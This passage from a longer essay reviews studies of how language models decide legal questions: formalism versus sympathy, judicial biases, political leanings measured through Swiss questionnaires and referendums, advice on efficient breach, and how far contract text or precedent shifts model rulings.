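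### Error or discretion?

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, as Klerman and Spamann did, but they warn against concluding that the judges were careless. South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgement, so a judge who thinks the place of the accident has the most significant relationship to the dispute has arguably applied the standard, even if her answer differs from the expected one. She may also have used that room to avoid a result she thought unfair.

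But discretion can't explain everything. Wyoming's rule leaves no comparable room for it, so if discretion were the whole explanation, judges in the Wyoming files would have followed the law almost every time. Klerman and Spamann would then have easily detected that the rule constrained judges far more than the standard did. Some of the judges probably got the law wrong. Federal judges normally have law clerks to research a point like this, and in the experiment the judges had less than an hour.

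The almost even split among the judges also doesn't make the accident a hard case, because a judge who applies Wyoming's rule in a South Dakota court has used the wrong source. Once a lawyer has identified the right doctrine, the Wyoming files have one answer, and the South Dakota files come close to having one. Neither set requires a choice like the one between Earl's and Gray's readings of the wills statute.

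GPT-5's perfect score is therefore good evidence about cases in Hart's core. It shows that a model can find the applicable doctrine in the materials and apply it regardless of which party the file makes more likeable. The war-crimes appeal is closer to a hard case, because a judge could lawfully follow the weak precedent or decline to. So GPT-4o's tendency to follow it doesn't show that its rulings were more correct than the judges'.

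### When a rule and fairness conflict

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied conflicts between a legal rule and a fair result, where no single answer is demonstrably correct. In an invented example, a tenant loses the right to renew her lease because her letter arrived a day late, though the delay did the landlord no harm. The rule favours the landlord, but most people would think it fairer for the tenant to win. Katz and Zamir gave short cases to laypeople, legal professionals (including judges) and three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions.

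Unlike people, the models largely didn't balance the rule against fairness. When Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, the models mostly ignored justice in both their decisions and their stated reasons. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the rules.

This makes it harder to call the models formalist by temperament. The same three models followed or abandoned the rules depending on the instruction, so whoever writes the instruction has a great deal of influence over who wins. In *Riggs*, the choice of instruction might have decided the case. Earl held that a principle of justice was part of the law, and a model that treats law and justice as alternatives has no obvious way to reach his position. If told to follow the law, it might take "the law" to mean the statute's words and side with Gray.

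Some of Katz and Zamir's results differ from Posner and Saran's. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, made them somewhat less formalist, though they remained much more rigid than people. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts. Katz and Zamir had many more decisions to analyze, which may have let them detect an effect too small to show up in a single appeal. They also found that giving the models precedents made little difference, whereas GPT-4o had responded strongly to precedent in the war-crimes case. The most likely reason is that precedent can change little when a model is already following a clear rule, while in the war-crimes appeal the precedent was the main reason to decide for either side.

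Katz has also studied how people and GPT-4o respond when the other party to a contract suffers hardship. In experiments described on his Bar-Ilan University research page, *AI and the Law*, people sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally correct and morally right.

The moral part of that answer matters for whether anyone has separated a model's values from its rulings. If GPT-4o enforces a contract strictly only because the law requires it, its training values may have played no part. If it also favours strict enforcement where the law would let a judge be lenient, strictness is itself a training value. A model could acquire the values behind formalism, such as reliability, in training like any others. An experiment that varies only sympathy can't detect a preference for strictness, because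 a model with a strong preference for strict rules and a model with no preferences would both ignore the sympathetic facts.

### Victims and prestigious defendants

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for two human biases besides sympathy. The virtuous victim effect is a tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has wronged her. The halo effect occurs when one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, affects unrelated judgements. Liu, whose paper gives a New Jersey high school as her affiliation, took stories from earlier studies and changed the names and numbers so that the models would be less likely to recognise them. She then varied one detail at a time and averaged ten answers for each version.

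In one story a student lends a classmate her iPad, and in a second version the classmate breaks it. People rate the student's moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale in the second version, although she behaves the same way in both. The models rated her between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher, so most of them had a stronger bias than people. A similar story about an assault was less informative because two of the models already gave the woman the full nine points in the version where nothing happened to her.

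The halo effect was generally weaker in the models than in people. When the employer in a discrimination case was a prestigious company, four of the five models awarded the employees between 1.6 and 2.1 times as much, and Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded about three times as much, which is close to the human figure. Most models gave a doctor and a receptionist similar sentences for embezzlement, but DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more. In a death-penalty case, an expert witness's university made little difference to any model that answered. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers in the embezzlement and death-penalty cases.

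Ten answers per version is a small sample, and some of the facts may be relevant. American courts can consider a defendant's wealth when they award damages as a punishment, and a prestigious firm is likely to be rich. A doctor who steals from patients also abuses a trust that a receptionist may not have. A lawyer would want to settle these points before calling the differences bias.

Still, Liu's results suggest that the kind of question matters. In the accident case, the models had to pick one of two states, and the law determined which. In the discrimination case, they had to name a sum of money with hardly any law to guide them, and the awards from Gemini 2.5 Flash ran from $20 million to $325 million. Katz and Zamir found much less random variation in models than in people, but short cases with a rule on one side leave less room for it. Irrelevant facts may influence a model more where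 the legal materials leave the amount open, as they do in much of sentencing and damages. GPT-5's performance on choice of law doesn't show that it would be equally steady there.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of criminal sentencing, is more favourable to the models. Every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did. The researchers recognise that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that closeness to the average suggests greater accuracy. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that had only learned the typical sentence for each offence would also score well. And if the judges shared a bias against some group of defendants, a model that matched their average would reproduce it.

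### The official story of judging

In the 2026 lecture that the University of Chicago Law School describes, Posner said that the models in his experiments behaved like formalists because models learn the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in judicial opinions. They have no access to the motives and institutional pressures that helped produce the decisions.

Spamann and Klöhn's experiment shows how this could happen. Their judges ruled differently for the two defendants and then wrote reasons that never mentioned the defendants' characters. If real opinions leave out the same things, a model that learns from a great many of them will find precedents and statutes deciding cases, and almost never find a judge who admits to having liked the defendant. Law students learn from the same opinions, which may be why GPT-4o resembled them. (Whether a model's own stated reasons are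 the real ones is a separate problem, and Posner doubts that they are.)

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Pretraining text also includes work by legal realists, biographies of judges and a great deal of journalism about their motives, so models see accounts of judges deciding on grounds other than the rules. Katz and Zamir's models readily abandoned the rules when told to pursue justice, which suggests that they had learned other ways of deciding and that the word "law" in the prompt led them to follow the rules. Post-training could also contribute to the formalism. Giving the war-crimes appeal to the same model before and after post-training would help show how much each stage contributes.

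Even if Posner is right, learning the official story wouldn't keep politics out of a model's rulings. Judges rarely write that they pitied a defendant, but they argue at length, in legal terms, for broad or narrow readings of the right to bear arms or the powers of federal agencies. A model can learn those positions from their opinions. The sympathy in these experiments was for one person in one case, whereas a political leaning concerns what a whole class of people is entitled to, and it can enter a ruling as an ordinary argument about what a statute means. A model could ignore that a union organiser is a devoted father and still tend to read labour statutes in favour of unions.

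## Which values do models bring, and do they change legal answers?

A researcher who suspects that a model reads labour statutes in favour of unions will probably start by measuring its political leaning, usually with a questionnaire. A leaning found this way counts as a training value only if it also affects the model's rulings, and a questionnaire can be a poor guide even to how the same model answers other political questions.

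### Swiss parties and Swiss referendums

The Political Compass is a popular online test in which people rate how far they agree with general statements. Their answers place them on two scales, from economic left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian. In *The Hidden Bias* (2025), every model tested scored as left-leaning and libertarian. Many earlier studies had similar results, so researchers often treat a left-leaning bias as a settled property of language models.

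Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two ways of measuring models' political leanings. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss candidates answer before elections. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. The models' positions were all close together and to the left of the average member's. They generally agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

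The second was a set of 48 proposals on which the Swiss had voted between March 2021 and March 2026. Barmettler gave these to nine leading models and told them to answer only yes or no. In the main version, the models saw a short official summary in German. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time, so the analysis covered the other eight, which now agreed most with parties in the centre. They agreed with Die Mitte, a centrist party, 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more.

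Barmettler also checked whether a model's position on the questionnaire predicted how far it sided with the left in the referendums, and found no detectable relationship. The rank correlation was -0.25, on a scale where 1 or -1 means one ordering perfectly predicts the other and 0 means it gives no information.

The Swiss results are evidence against the idea that a model has a fixed bias, which somebody could measure once and allow for whenever the model decided a case. All eight models moved in the same direction between the questionnaire and the referendums, which would rarely happen by chance. The correlation is much weaker evidence. With eight models, it would have had to be about 0.74 in size to pass the usual test of significance, and the models were so close together on the questionnaire that their order there may have been partly due to chance. The test could easily have missed a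 moderate correlation.

It is also unclear why the lean moved. Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a specific bill has drawbacks. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most bills will agree with them less often without becoming more right-wing in the ordinary sense. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large fit this description well. Grok answered yes to 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral to 8, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

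However, the contrast between abstract principles and concrete bills is less sharp than this explanation requires. One Smartvote question asks about a fairly concrete policy, a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The questionnaire prompts also included arguments on both sides, unlike the short referendum summaries. The questionnaire and the referendums covered different policies, so the choice of topics may account for some of the shift.

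The models may also have memorised the results. GPT-5.4 matched the voters' decision on 47 of the 48 proposals, and newspapers had reported most of those results before its release. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model came out, but there were few such votes. Memorisation could also determine which party a model agreed with, although Barmettler argues that it wouldn't. A model that repeated the results would agree most with whichever party had backed the winning side most often, which could well be a centrist party.

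Some models' answers also depended on the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral Large did so on only half. Llama 4 Maverick answered yes to 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. A single bias score for Mistral Large or Llama 4 Maverick would therefore mean little.

### Advice on breaking a contract

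Suppose a carpenter has agreed to fit a kitchen, and another customer then offers her a job for the same week that is worth $3,000 more to her. She could break the first contract, pay the first customer the $2,000 needed to leave them as well off as if she had done the work, and still gain $1,000. Lawyers call this an efficient breach.

Legal theorists disagree about whether it is wrong to break a contract and pay damages. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that the duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't. Richard Posner, a former federal judge, developed this into the view that a contract is an option to perform or pay. Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher, replies that someone who deliberately breaks a promise makes a decision that belonged to the other party, and that money doesn't fully repair this.

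In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) gave five models economically identical facts and collected 158,388 recommendations. GPT-5 advised breach 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. Rizner reports in a summary of the same title that the Gemini models fell in between, with Gemini Pro at 71.3%.

Every model also correctly calculated that breach becomes profitable at about $2,001. Claude and GPT-5 therefore made different recommendations despite having the same facts and agreeing on the arithmetic, so Claude's advice to keep the contract can't be explained by an overestimate of the damages.

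The natural interpretation is that Claude gave more weight to keeping a promise, but Rizner says only that the gap "may" reflect different norms. A cautious lawyer could also advise the carpenter to keep her word because lawsuits are expensive, losses are hard to estimate, and customers talk to one another. Someone who saw nothing immoral in breach could accept all of these prudential reasons. An experimenter could separate the moral and prudential explanations by stating that the first customer has already agreed to accept $2,000 if the carpenter withdraws, and that nobody else will hear of it. If a model still told the carpenter to fit the first kitchen, prudence would be a poor explanation.

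Rizner and Krzus also added a liquidated-damages clause to some versions of the contract, fixing in advance what a party must pay for not performing. In earlier experiments by Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, such clauses made people more willing to break a contract, apparently because they took a stated price as permission. The clause had a similar effect on the models, raising the rate at which they advised breach by 8.9 percentage points on average, with increases of 19.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.1 for Claude Opus 4.1. The average probably understates the effect on models whose rate could still rise, since GPT-5 already advised breach every time without the clause.

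The effect of the clause is harder to classify as bias than the gap between the models, because the clause is part of the legal materials. One reasonable reading is that the parties foresaw non-performance and agreed on its price, so a model that takes the clause into account may be interpreting the contract well.

In another set of prompts, the experimenters told the models to act as the client's attorney. This raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0, while GPT-5's stayed at 100%. Perhaps the role made Claude give more weight to the client's financial interest and Gemini to the risk of a lawsuit, both of which lawyers are supposed to consider. Whatever the reason, a law firm couldn't assume that the same instruction would push different models toward the same professional norm.

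The task, however, was to give advice, not to decide a case. American contract law ordinarily makes the party who breaks a contract pay compensation and does not punish her for breaking it deliberately, so a lawyer could properly give either recommendation. A judge in a later lawsuit would have to decide whether there was a breach and what the first customer had lost, and GPT-5 and Claude might well agree on both. Their difference would be more likely to matter if the law required a value judgment, such as whether someone had acted in good faith, but the advice rates can't show whether it would.

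Two models can also give the same answers on settled law but different advice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did well in Posner and Saran's road-accident case, but they differed by nearly 29 points on breach, where the law leaves the choice to the client.

The large number of recommendations makes the percentages precise for these prompts, but the study compares only five models, all from 2025. Rizner is a product manager at Filevine, the legal software company that issued the study as a working paper. He recommends that lawyers disclose which models they use, check important advice on several systems, and consider naming a "model of record" in the contract. A legal software company could profit if lawyers worried about which model they use. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but someone without a commercial interest needs to replicate them.

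### Opinions on Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) used questions closer to the ones judges decide, based on surveys in which political scientists had asked Americans about 32 Supreme Court cases. For each question, respondents read two opposing opinions and chose the one they shared. In one case, the Court had ruled against limits on religious gatherings during the Covid pandemic. Among the respondents, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats agreed with the Court.

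Xu and colleagues asked eight models from 2024 or earlier the same questions, thirty times per case, varying the wording and presenting the options in both orders. They then looked for similar opinions in five public collections of training text. For each case, they searched each collection for documents that mentioned the topic or the parties, and had Llama 3 70B rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. They used the average rating to measure the opinion expressed in that collection.

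The results for OLMo are the most informative because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, trained it on one of those five collections. Its answers correlated with that collection at 0.57 in one version and 0.63 in another. Most of the models showed no significant correlation with the survey respondents. Llama 3 70B was one exception. Its answers correlated at 0.48 with those of Democrats and at 0.53 with a collection resembling its training text, a difference that chance could explain. So these models would have been a poor source for a judge who wanted to learn what the public thinks.

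The match with the training text doesn't prove that the text caused the opinions. The search terms included the names of the parties, so many of the documents probably discussed the ruling itself, and some of the agreement may come from memorized outcomes. The ratings were also rough, correlating at 0.68 with those of human readers who checked a sample.

This evidence is also limited because the models were answering "What do you think?", which is a request for an opinion, and the prompts included a sentence or two of legal argument but no precedents or detailed facts. Judge Gray voted against his own sympathies, and a model could likewise disapprove of a law in a survey but uphold it when given the statute and the case file.

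### GPT-4 and the Italian Constitution

In *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, Bignotti and Camassa (2024) studied GPT-4 Turbo's constitutional arguments using 17 rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court from 1975 to 2023 on abortion, assisted reproduction, same-sex parents and the end of life. In each case, an applicant argued that a law was unconstitutional, the State defended the law if it took part, and the Court ruled. Bignotti and Camassa described each case to the April 2024 version of the model and asked five times for its own position.

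To compare the arguments, they used a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point in space. They trained it on pairs of arguments they had labelled as agreeing or opposed, until it placed agreeing arguments close together and opposed ones far apart. They could then measure how far GPT-4's arguments were from everyone else's.

In all five runs, GPT-4 was closest to the applicants, at a distance of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, compared with about 0.4 from the Court and about 0.65 to 0.7 from the State. The pattern also held in cases where the Court had rejected the challenge, so GPT-4 wasn't just reproducing the outcomes. Bignotti and Camassa conclude that GPT-4 favoured progressive readings of the constitution and often ignored opposing values. For example, when asked about research on embryos, it did not weigh scientific progress against protecting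 the embryo.

This is suggestive, but the applicants were usually both the progressive side and the ones challenging the law. A model that tends to agree with challengers would have produced the same distances. The prompts may have encouraged this tendency, since they described each dispute from the point at which someone had questioned the law. Bignotti and Camassa noticed that the original case descriptions contained traces of the parties' views and repeated the test with shorter descriptions, but even these included the constitutional question as the challenger had posed it. Cases in which a conservative applicant challenges a progressive law would distinguish a progressive leaning from a tendency to agree with challengers.

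The experiment also can't show that GPT-4 was wrong about the law. The Court upheld some of the challenges, and in those cases its arguments were almost as close to GPT-4's as the applicants' were. In cases about equality or personal liberty, the constitutional text uses moral words, and a progressive interpretation may be the one that best fits the precedents. A follower of Dworkin would want to know whether GPT-4 reached its view by interpreting the Italian legal record or by applying opinions it would hold under any constitution, and the distances between arguments don't show which it did. The model is now more than two years old, so we can infer little about current models from its leanings.

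### Pretraining or post-training?

If leanings come mainly from post-training, a developer can change them fairly easily, and training aimed at even-handedness has a good chance of working. If they come from pretraining, the developer has to deal with a source spread through an enormous body of text. *The Hidden Bias* suggests training data as the likely source, but a questionnaire given to finished models can't show which stage produced the leanings.

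Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify samples of pretraining and post-training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, and among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a ratio of between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The post-training data for OLMo 3, a later version of the Allen Institute's model, contained a smaller share of political documents but leaned further left. The ratio was 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the data that teach a model which of two answers people prefer.

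Ceron and colleagues then tested the models on statements from European voting questionnaires, grouped into eight policy areas. OLMo 3 leaned in the same directions before post-training as after it, but more weakly. Its early leanings may have been somewhat stronger than they appeared, because models often give erratic answers before post-training. The correlation between the model's positions and those in its training text was above 0.9 at every stage.

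These high correlations don't settle which training stage produced the lean. They rest on eight policy areas, and the data for both stages leaned the same way in all eight, so either stage could have produced a model that matched both sets of data. The finding that the lean was present before post-training is better evidence that pretraining contributes, though it comes from a single family of models.

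Experiments that change one stage while holding the other fixed give clearer answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on different sets of example answers and tracked their responses to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. One set was real conversations with an older chatbot that tended to avoid taking sides. Training on it raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Another set, of synthetic exercises, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. The copies started from the same pretrained model, so the example answers must have caused the difference.

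The next step, training on preferences between answers, usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets tend to express much the same values, so the model has little to learn from. When they built pairs with clearly different values, the training did change the models' positions. But they may understate what the standard data can do. On climate change, two of the three training methods they tried raised support by 20 and 27 points, more than the synthetic exercises had changed the Llama model's support for immigration.

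In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) varied the other stage, pretraining. In post-training, many developers use scores from a separate reward model, which is a pretrained language model further trained to score answers as human raters would. They studied ten reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked at the score for every possible word. In an earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same human preferences, variants of "Love" scored highest on the Gemma version and variants of "Freedom" on the Llama version.

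More broadly, the Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying models before any post-training. It appeared again when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, and it persisted when they varied the amount of data. The result shows that the same human ratings can produce different values, depending on the pretrained model that learns from them. But preferences between single words are very different from legal judgement, and they are too weak a basis for predicting that a Llama model will favour liberty in constitutional cases.

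Pretraining and post-training therefore both contribute. Barmettler thinks post-training is the more likely cause of the shared lean, partly because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to the Swiss questionnaire. He also cites research in which models started near the political centre and moved left in post-training. The similarity between countries is weaker evidence than it seems, because it could also come from pretraining. Ceron and colleagues compared pretraining collections from different organisations and found that the collections' political positions correlated at 0.96 on average. If Chinese developers also pretrain on large amounts of text from the international web, their models could acquire much the same leanings as Western ones before post-training begins.

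A more useful experiment for law would combine these designs with a real dispute. A researcher could take one pretrained model, post-train two copies on example answers that differ only in how strictly they treat rules, and give both copies the Palmer papers. If the copies agreed that a will needs two witnesses but disagreed about whether Elmer should inherit, the value that decided the hard case would have come from the example answers.

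## Can the effect of the legal materials be measured apart from what the model already believed?

An experimenter can keep the model fixed, vary the law in the prompt, and see how closely its rulings follow the changes. This requires none of the money, expertise or access to the model's weights needed to retrain it on different example answers.

The materials effect is how much a ruling changes when only the legal materials change. The residual lean is the tendency toward one side that remains after accounting for the materials. An experimenter can estimate both by comparing the model's rulings on two versions of a case in which the law favors opposite sides. A version with no law shows how the model rules without legal materials.

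### Three versions of one case

In an invented example, a courier sues a delivery company for sick pay, which a statute gives only to employees. The experimenter runs three versions of the case file through the model many times each, with the same facts, parties and question. In the first, the state's highest court has held that couriers who can't set their own prices are employees. In the second, the same court has held, in an opinion of the same length and tone, that such couriers are independent contractors. The third omits the statute and the precedent.

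Suppose the courier wins 90% of the runs with favourable law, 30% with the law reversed, and 70% with no law. The simplest measure of the effect of the legal materials is the difference between 90% and 30%, or 60 percentage points. But percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so a precedent that moves one model from 50% to 80% can't add 30 points for a model that already favours the courier 90% of the time. Statisticians therefore often convert the percentage into odds and take the natural logarithm of the odds, called the logit.

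| Law in the file | Courier wins | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| Reversed | 30% | 3 to 7 | -0.85 |
| None | 70% | 7 to 3 | 0.85 |

The simplest formula adds a lean and a push from the law:

logit P = b + m·s

Here P is the courier's share of wins, b is the residual lean, m is the materials effect, and s is +1 when the law favours her and -1 when it is reversed. The two versions that include law give b + m = 2.20 and b - m = -0.85, so b is about 0.68 and m about 1.52. The residual lean alone would give the courier about 66% of wins, or odds of about 2 to 1. The precedent multiplies those odds by about 4.6 when it favours her and divides them by the same factor when it is reversed.

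A residual lean of 66% may reflect more than the model's values, because the formula combines several influences in b. The facts are the same in every version, and they may favour the courier for good legal reasons, for example if the company fixed her hours and disciplined her for lateness. The model may also predict that workers will win such cases, or tend to side with whoever is suing.

### Why the version with no law can differ

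The file with no law need not produce 66% too, even though no precedent is pushing the model either way. With a hundred runs, the gap between 66% and 70% could easily be chance, but the two figures could still differ after a million runs.

The main reason is that a model still knows a lot of law when its prompt contains no statute. It may rule on the courier's claim by recalling how courts elsewhere have treated couriers. If most of those courts ruled for the couriers, the 70% includes a guess about the law as well as any lean of the model's own. In the other versions, the precedent in the file replaces much of that guesswork.

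The value of b is also accurate only if the two precedents are equally strong. If the favourable one came from the state's highest court and the unfavourable one from a trial court, the formula would count the difference in authority as a lean toward the courier. Leaving out the law also changes the task. A model may rule that a claimant who cites no authority hasn't proved her case, or it may refuse to rule, and the experimenter then has to decide how to count the refusals.

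So b and m would have been the same whether the courier won 20% or 95% of the runs with no law. That baseline is still useful, because if she wins 90% of the runs without any law, winning 90% with a favourable precedent is no evidence that the model used the precedent.

### When values decide how much a precedent counts

The formula treats the law and the lean as having separate effects that add up. That is reasonable when the model's preference and the law's strength are both fixed. In a hard case, though, a value can affect the ruling by determining how much a precedent counts. Landon set the *Armstrong* insurance case aside because a will is not an insurance policy, while Earl relied on it. If Earl found the two cases alike because he hated to see a murderer rewarded, his values influenced the ruling through the precedent.

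A second, hypothetical model would split evenly between the courier and the company without any precedent. It gives a precedent for couriers a weight of 2.5 and a precedent against them a weight of 0.5, because it readily finds reasons to distinguish rulings that go against workers. The courier wins about 92% of the runs with favourable law and 38% with the law reversed. The formula then gives a b of 1.0, or a residual lean of 73%, and an m of 1.5, almost the same as for the original model. Both numbers are misleading, because this model has no standing preference for the courier and the m of 1.5 averages two very different weights, although the model mostly ignores precedent against couriers.

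A formula with two unknowns can always fit two measurements perfectly, so the fit can't show whether the formula is wrong. The experimenter needs more versions, such as ones in which both precedents get gradually older, less similar on their facts and less authoritative. As the precedents weakened, a model with a constant lean of 1.0 would move toward 73% in both directions, while the model that weighs them unevenly would move toward 50%.

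Human readers seem to let their preferences affect what they find in a text. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites an experiment by Ward Farnsworth and two colleagues in which people's policy preferences strongly biased their views on whether a statute was ambiguous. A reader who finds a statute she dislikes ambiguous gives herself room to depart from it. Moreover, Dworkin treats deciding how much a principle weighs as part of legal reasoning. On his view, even a perfect estimate of m would include some moral judgement, and subtracting b from a ruling would not remove it.

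### Hidden clauses in real contracts

Arbel and Hoffman, two American law professors, ran experiments on contracts that don't cover the point in dispute. Courts sometimes supply the missing term. Scholars have generally assumed that the rest of the contract is weak evidence of what the parties wanted, so a judge who fills the gap must draw on something else, such as commercial custom or her own policy preferences. If the rest of the contract is better evidence than they assumed, judges and models have less need to rely on their own values.

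To test the assumption, Arbel and Hoffman took three real contracts and hid one term in each. For each contract, they wrote a dispute that the hidden term would settle, gave readers the rest of the text, and asked them to choose among four answers. Arbel and Hoffman knew what the parties had written, so they could mark the answers right or wrong.

One contract was between a talent agency and a rapper who, in the invented dispute, cancels a show after an injury. The hidden term gave the agency its commission anyway, unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation. Another was a law firm's fee agreement with an injured worker who accepts a $60,000 settlement directly from his employer the day after signing. Under the hidden term, he owed the firm its full percentage. The remaining contract was for a bottle manufacturer to supply a tea company, and the dispute was over extra bottles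 made because of a sales forecast.

| Readers | Found the hidden term |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six models | 88% |

Seventy-seven law students did slightly better than the public. The lawyers, who had practiced for a median of 18.5 years, did better than the other people, but by too little to rule out chance. The models scored between 70% (GLM 5.1) and 100% (Claude Opus 4.6). Some people may not have read the online survey's long documents closely, which could explain part of the gap between them and the models.

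The models did less well on details. A follow-up question tested a further consequence of the hidden term, and the models answered both this and the main question correctly only 54% of the time, compared with roughly 26% for people and about 6% for guessing. On the bottle contract, the models gave the right main answer in 84 runs but did not find the right price in any of them. In nearly all of these runs, they chose the price printed in the contract's opening section, though the hidden term set a different one.

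Part of the success also came from easy clues. Another section of the talent agency's contract included the sentence "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission," which gave a reader most of the answer. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that a term the parties wrote down may leave more traces in the rest of a document than a term they never discussed.

### Reversing and withholding the contracts

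To find out how much the models relied on the text, Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test but gave the models only each contract's title and the dispute. Accuracy fell from 88% to 68%. In another test, they rewrote each contract with a model's help so that it favoured the opposite party, and kept the questions and possible answers the same. Accuracy in that test was 60%.

The 60% is hard to interpret because Arbel and Hoffman don't say plainly which answer counted as right for a reversed contract. If the original answer counted, the models stuck to it in 60% of the runs even though the new text supported the opposite answer. If the answer that fitted the new text counted, the models followed the text in 60% of the runs and stuck to the original answer in at most 40%. In the terms of the courier example, m would be about 0.8 in the first case and at least 1.2 in the second. These figures are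 rough because they pool three very different contracts. Arbel and Hoffman describe the models as "excessively obstinate" in this test, which fits either interpretation. Also, nobody had signed the reversed contracts, so the correct answer was only the opinion of whoever rewrote them.

Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one-third from the language of the particular contract. They don't show the calculation, but a simple one based on their figures gives the same split. The models scored 43 points above random guessing without the contract and 63 points above with it, and 43 is about two-thirds of 63.

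That average combines very different results. The models did at least as well without the document as with it on the fee agreement and the bottle contract, but their accuracy without it was barely better than guessing on the talent agency's contract. General expectations could therefore account for all of the success on two of the contracts and hardly any on the third, and a different choice of contracts could have produced almost any fraction. The two-thirds figure also doesn't measure the effect of values, because answers given without the document reflect everything a model brings to the case, including its legal knowledge and expectations.

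Arbel and Hoffman also worried that the models might be getting hints from the multiple-choice options, so they collected 145 recent agreements and asked a yes-or-no question about who should win. In an initial set of sixty agreements, the models were right 76% of the time when given only a description of the dispute, and adding the contract raised this only to 82%. The contract made much more difference in disputes that other models had mostly got wrong without it, where accuracy rose from 26% to 49%. That effect is large, but guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no question, so the contracts stopped the models from being systematically wrong about these disputes but didn't make them reliable.

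### Unusual terms

A larger test used 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed with the US securities regulator in 2025 or 2026. Six models found the hidden term 87% of the time. They did best on documents that lawyers copy from standard forms (98% on promissory notes) and worst on terms that parties tend to negotiate (61% on clauses about who covers whose losses).

The models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden term matched the usual market practice or legal default, and 59.8% when it departed from the default. A model that only recited the usual term would have scored close to zero on the unusual ones, so the 59.8% is good evidence that the models were using the text. It is less reliable as an estimate of how much they used it, because a model wrote the test questions and a model judged which terms were unusual, a classification Arbel and Hoffman call suggestive. They also report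 no version of this test with the contracts withheld, so some correct answers may have come from the wording of the dispute.

All six models got the same five contracts wrong, and in each the hidden term reversed a conventional default. One was a licence that let the buyer pass its rights on to anyone without asking. On two of the five, all six models chose the same wrong answer. A court that consulted several models about an unusual contract could therefore get the same wrong answer from all of them.

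Arbel and Hoffman note that 60% is still better than any group of people achieved. But they report no human scores for the reversed contracts or the unusual terms. The lawyers' 59% comes from the three original contracts, on which the models scored 88%. Lawyers might do much worse than 59% on unusual terms, or their experience with odd clients might help them.

The drop matters because a party who bargains for an unusual term depends on the court to read the contract closely. If a model rules by what similar contracts normally contain, it will usually be right, but its mistakes will mostly affect people who bargained for something different.

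### Is there an answer key for the law?

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that language models are not yet fit for interpreting law in judges' chambers, partly because their results change with details that should not matter. In a dispute over which of two divorce filings counted under a prenuptial agreement, one OpenAI model favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1, but a later version favored the first by more than 2 to 1.

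Arbel and Hoffman reply that the effect of wording varies widely from question to question. Jonathan Choi, a critic of AI judging, had put five contested legal questions to GPT-4.1 in 2,000 wordings each, and Arbel and Hoffman recalculated his figures. By their estimate, rewording changed the verdict at most 3% of the time on two of the questions, but between 28% and 52% on the two least stable. An experimenter who compares versions of a case should therefore try many wordings of each, or she may mistake the effect of a phrase for the effect of the law. Arbel and Hoffman would also let parties name a model in the contract, so that nobody can pick a favourable one later.

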